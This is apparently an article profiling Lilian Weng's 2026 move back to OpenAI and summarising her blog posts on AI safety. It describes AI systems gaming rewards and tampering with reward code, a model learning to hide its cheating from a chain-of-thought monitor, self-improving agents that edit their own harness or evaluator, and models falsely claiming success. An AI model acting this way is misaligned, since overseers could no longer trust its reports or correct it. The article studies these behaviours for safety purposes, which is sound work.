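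Other labs had similar trouble keeping researchers, so this does not necessarily reflect badly on Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Google had just lost prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits had soon left. Researchers told Axios that access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds matter to them as well as money. A start-up with $2 billion is at a disadvantage to OpenAI in computing power.

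### The return in July 2026

Weng published her farewell note to Thinking Machines on 27 July 2026. She cited her health and said she wanted a more predictable job with a narrower scope, and no longer wanted to be a co-founder. Her last day was 28 July, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had hired her.

Reports put the gap between Weng leaving Thinking Machines Lab and returning to OpenAI at one or two days, depending on when they start counting. The Next Web reports that she stepped down on Tuesday, her last day, while Huxiu dates her departure note to Monday, local time. iFeng's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026) dates the note to the 28th, probably because it was already Tuesday in China. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN carried OpenAI's confirmation at 6:11 a.m. on the 30th, which was Wednesday afternoon in California.

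According to CFi.CN's *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026), OpenAI described her new group as a senior team that would speed up the company's internal research, especially on recursive self-improvement. Huxiu adds that the team would support work across OpenAI's research groups, which suggests that it would help other researchers use AI in their own projects rather than train a flagship model. iFeng wrote that she would build an assembly line for new GPT models, but this was the writer's embellishment, not OpenAI's description.

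Her team joined a programme that already had a timetable. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called a fully automated AI researcher the company's "North Star" for the next few years. According to iFeng, OpenAI wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself, and a system of many agents by March 2028 that could form hypotheses, design experiments and draw conclusions. Weng arrived about a month before the first target date, too late to have contributed much to meeting it.

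On 8 September OpenAI published an account of its progress. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), the company's AI agents were now doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. Pachocki, who had set the goal and had served with Weng on the board's safety committee in 2024, called AI an "alien mind" and said he hoped for a slowdown. He was thus publicly uneasy about the speed of the work that OpenAI had just hired Weng to accelerate.

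No report of her appointment mentions safety duties for her team. OpenAI assigned those elsewhere. The spokesperson who denied the end of Preparedness listed self-improvement among the subjects whose leads report to Jain, and Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. This separation is much clearer than the one Weng worked under in 2024. Its advantage is that the people judging whether self-improvement is becoming dangerous don't report to the person whose job is to speed it up. But it leaves OpenAI's most experienced safety manager without a formal part in that judgment. She may have an informal one, since press statements about new hires are short and someone who spent years running Safety Systems is unlikely to ignore the risks of her own project.

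The job Weng chose also bears on why she left in 2024. She came back to speed up OpenAI's research, in the same month that OpenAI lost its head of Safety Systems and reorganised its safety teams. If she had left because OpenAI neglected safety, she might have come back to fix that instead.

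## What Weng has written and said about AI safety

Weng has set out most of her public views on AI safety on Lil'Log, a technical blog she has kept since 2017. On its front page, she calls the posts her "learning notes". Most are long surveys of other people's research, and she seldom argues for a position of her own. When she does, she usually writes "I" or "we", so her judgments are fairly easy to tell apart from the work she is summarising.

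Her safety posts have tended to reflect her job at the time. In *Reducing Toxicity in Language Models* (March 2021), written soon after she took over applied research, she noted that models trained on web text unavoidably pick up toxic behaviour and that researchers had no agreed definition of unsafe content. In October 2023 she wrote about adversarial attacks, which could still make models misbehave despite her team's efforts to make them safe by default. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (July 2024) covers fabricated answers and reports that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge makes such answers more likely.

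### Reward hacking

Thirteen days after her last day at OpenAI, Weng published a survey of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward through a flaw in how the reward is defined or measured, without doing the intended task. Weng (2024), in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, divides it into two types:

- environment or goal misspecification: the reward leaves out or distorts something its designers wanted, and the agent exploits the gap
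- reward tampering: the agent interferes with the mechanism that produces the reward, for example by editing the code that calculates it

Some researchers treat tampering as a separate problem from reward hacking, but Weng prefers to use the term more broadly. Its meaning is still unsettled. In one common sense, according to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, nobody can identify reward hacking from behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the model was trained on and which one its developers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave a formal definition that compares two reward functions. A proxy reward is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Weng's definition is looser, which suits a survey but would be awkward for counting cases.

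One of her examples is an agent that learns to ride a bicycle to a goal. It is rewarded for getting closer but not penalized for moving away, so it may learn to ride in tiny circles near the goal. Suppose each metre gained earns 1 point. An agent that starts 10 metres away would earn 10 points by riding straight to the goal, but 100 points by riding 1 metre closer and back again 100 times.

Potential-based shaping, which Weng takes from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. Each move to a new state s′ then earns an extra reward:

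F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, moving from 10 metres to 9 earns −9 − (−10) = 1. Moving back earns −1, so returning to the starting point earns nothing overall. Weng writes that the discounted sum of these extra rewards is guaranteed to be 0, which is a little too strong. Over n moves the middle terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). This total doesn't depend on the route between the two states, so the extra rewards don't change the agent's best strategy. But shaping only stops the extra rewards from doing harm, and if the original reward is wrong, the agent will still learn the wrong thing.

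Weng expects reward hacking to become more common as models improve, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes. Her main evidence is an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022), who tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments. Larger models generally did better on the flawed reward and worse on the true one. Her survey also cites Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that larger language models over-optimised against a reward model less than smaller ones did, which fits her expectation less well.

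Later work is also mixed. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to train models to hack with reinforcement learning. In their fine-tuning experiments, hacking generalized from one problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models. Capability is clearly not the only factor. The nature of the problem may also have changed since 2024. The essay *reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* argues that current models probably understand that their hacks go against what the user wants. The agent in another of Weng's examples, which steered a racing boat in circles to keep hitting the same green blocks, had no such understanding.

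The part of the survey closest to her own work covers language models that grade other models' answers, as in rule-based rewards. Weng reports that GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer it read first and that models preferred their own outputs. She calls such biases especially concerning when the grades are used as a training reward. Human graders can also be misled, and Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

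Weng wrote that research into practical remedies "remains limited", especially for language models, and called for more of it. Her own review of the remedies is short. Most of the ideas come from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, whose proposals include capping the reward, isolating the agent from its reward signal, and planting deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. She also explains decoupled approval, in which people rate an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out, so that the agent's action can't corrupt the feedback on it. Detection looked weak, because none of the detectors that Pan and colleagues tried scored above 60% in every environment, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

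She hoped to cover mitigation in a separate post soon, but her next one, five months later, was about reasoning. Other researchers have since covered part of the topic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups remedies by the cause they address: rewards that compress a complicated goal into a simple score, training that amplifies the resulting errors, and models and evaluators that adapt to each other. It lists autonomous agents and the oversight of increasingly capable systems among the problems that remain open.

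### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

The next post, *Why We Think* (Weng, 2025), is about chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Weng thanks Schulman, her co-founder at Thinking Machines Lab, for "direct edits", so some of the post's judgments may be partly his.

Weng explains that such text helps because it lets a model do more computation before it answers. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that it writes. A model with 10 billion parameters can use about 20 billion operations on a one-token answer, or about 20 trillion if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, and it can write more when a question is harder. It can also make several attempts and choose the most common answer, or revise a single attempt, although revision sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Extra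 thinking doesn't replace a capable model, and Weng cites Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that it closed small gaps in ability on easy and medium questions but helped much less on hard ones.

A model's written reasoning is useful for safety because people and other models can read it. Weng reports that monitoring it catches reward hacking effectively, even when the monitor is a weaker model. This depends on the text reflecting how the model reached its answer, and she warns against assuming that it does. Researchers test whether it does by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it.

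Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints more often than ordinary models did. But when they trained a model with a faulty grader that rewarded wrong answers, it exploited the fault on more than 99% of prompts and, in over half of the environments, mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it couldn't be certain that written reasoning was either understandable or faithful.

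*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that a model's reasoning in text doesn't always match what the model is doing, but argues that people often draw much bigger conclusions from this than the evidence supports. Weng mostly avoids that mistake, treating written reasoning as useful evidence that may be incomplete.

Weng's firmest advice is to be "very cautious" about penalising a model during training for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning, or to avoid doing so altogether. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when a monitor spotted cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated a little less often, but it learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning, so the monitor missed the cheating that remained.

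Rewarding a model based on the length of its reasoning can also backfire. Yeo and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Weng also reviews, rewarded correct reasoning more if it was short and penalised wrong reasoning less if it was long. On hard questions the model learned to repeat text instead of trying to answer, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition. The result supports Weng's advice, although it involved padding rather than concealment. She warned that new tricks could keep appearing as each one was patched.

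Putting no training pressure on a model's reasoning may not be enough, though. In an experiment described in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, a user told Claude to think only about cute animals while solving an arithmetic problem. Claude's reasoning contained no step-by-step working, and it answered −32 instead of the correct −18. If training puts no pressure on the reasoning, it is odd that a user's instructions can control it so well. One explanation is that habits learned for answers carry over to the reasoning. If so, pressure on the answers alone might teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning.

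### Self-improvement through the harness

Weng published her most forward-looking post, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026), on 4 July 2026, about three weeks before she returned to OpenAI. The post is about the harness, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex depend on one. A harness typically runs the model in a loop of planning, acting, testing and improving. It also keeps long records in files, because they would exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and it can start other agents to work in parallel.

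Weng thinks the near-term path to recursive self-improvement is unlikely to start with a model rewriting its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. She predicts that AI systems will instead improve the harness. Better harnesses would then let AI do more of the research that produces new models, and smarter models would keep the harnesses from becoming too elaborate. Models may eventually absorb many of the improvements, much as better models made clever prompt-writing less important, but people will still have to specify goals and constraints. Both in the post and when announcing it on X, she said it was hard to forecast how far self-improvement would rely on harnesses.

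The post was widely discussed, and Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that readers thought it shifted the idea of self-improvement from weights to harnesses. That November, SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, held its first summit in San Francisco and listed Weng as a featured speaker under her old title at Thinking Machines Lab.

An early example in her survey is the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then applies itself to its own code:

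Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁; M)

The improver is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and its score is its average success over a set of tasks. Each version produces the next by improving itself. With GPT-4 the results got better from round to round, but with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they got worse. Weng concludes that recursion isn't enough without a capable model.

Two later systems raised scores substantially without changing the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing collection of coding agents. It favours parents that score well and have few descendants, has each one edit its own harness, and keeps the offspring that do well enough. Self-Harness groups an agent's failures by cause, has the same model propose small repairs, and accepts a repair only if scores don't fall on either the original tasks or a held-out set.

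| System | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Self-Harness | MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2, held-out tasks | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Self-Harness | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2, held-out tasks | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Self-Harness | GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench 2, held-out tasks | 42.9% | 57.1% |

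The gains were biggest when the starting harness was simple and had plenty of room for improvement. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a smaller rise on Terminal-Bench 2, from 69.7 to 77.0, for an agent that already scored well.

It is also unclear what kind of improvement these scores measure. *SIA* (Hebbar et al., 2026) argues that harness edits mostly fix software problems, such as badly parsed output or failed calls that need retrying, and rarely add expert reasoning that the model lacked. The system it presents updates the model's weights as well as the harness. Weng finds this direction interesting but the evidence "provisional", because the baselines were weak and the model doing the tasks was much weaker than the ones directing it.

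Another paper, described in AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack*, found that the quality of the model writing the harness updates made a difference of at most 3.1 points. The benefit varied much more with the benchmark and the model using the harness. This fits Weng's view that the model's own intelligence still matters most, but suggests that intelligence may matter more for using a good harness than for writing one.

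Her main safety concern is which parts of itself a system is allowed to edit. She compares a harness to an operating system and worries about programs that can rewrite the system they run on. Reward hacking becomes more serious here, because an agent that improves itself against unit tests may overfit to them, and one graded by a judge model may learn that judge's weaknesses. Weng therefore thinks the evaluator and the permission controls should probably be outside the self-improvement loop, along with held-out tests, audits of what the agent did, and human review of important decisions.

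This protection could also limit what the loop achieves. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Philipp Schmid's website, distinguishes improvement against a fixed standard from truly recursive improvement, in which a system also gets better at judging its own work. By that definition, most of Weng's examples are ordinary self-improvement. The essay also requires the tests to stay independent of the agent as they get harder, which is compatible with Weng's position, but someone still has to make them harder. Weng leaves open how much of this oversight people can automate.

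Research is a particularly difficult case because good taste and long-term value are hard to score. She cites Trehan and Chopra (2026), who gave language models four research ideas and only basic tools. Only one became a finished paper, and the models sometimes declared success after noisy or failed experiments. The low completion rate may already be out of date, given the progress OpenAI reported in September. False claims of success are a more lasting problem, since more output means more claims to check. Weng suspects that models are bad at abandoning a hypothesis partly because scientists publish so few failures, and she wants harnesses to preserve failed attempts.

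She also warns that self-improving systems can settle on variations of a single solution, and that coding agents can complete their immediate task while making a shared codebase harder to maintain. For many of these problems, she proposes that people should "move up the stack, not be removed from the loop", supervising at the right moments and level of detail. She doesn't specify which decisions people should continue to make.
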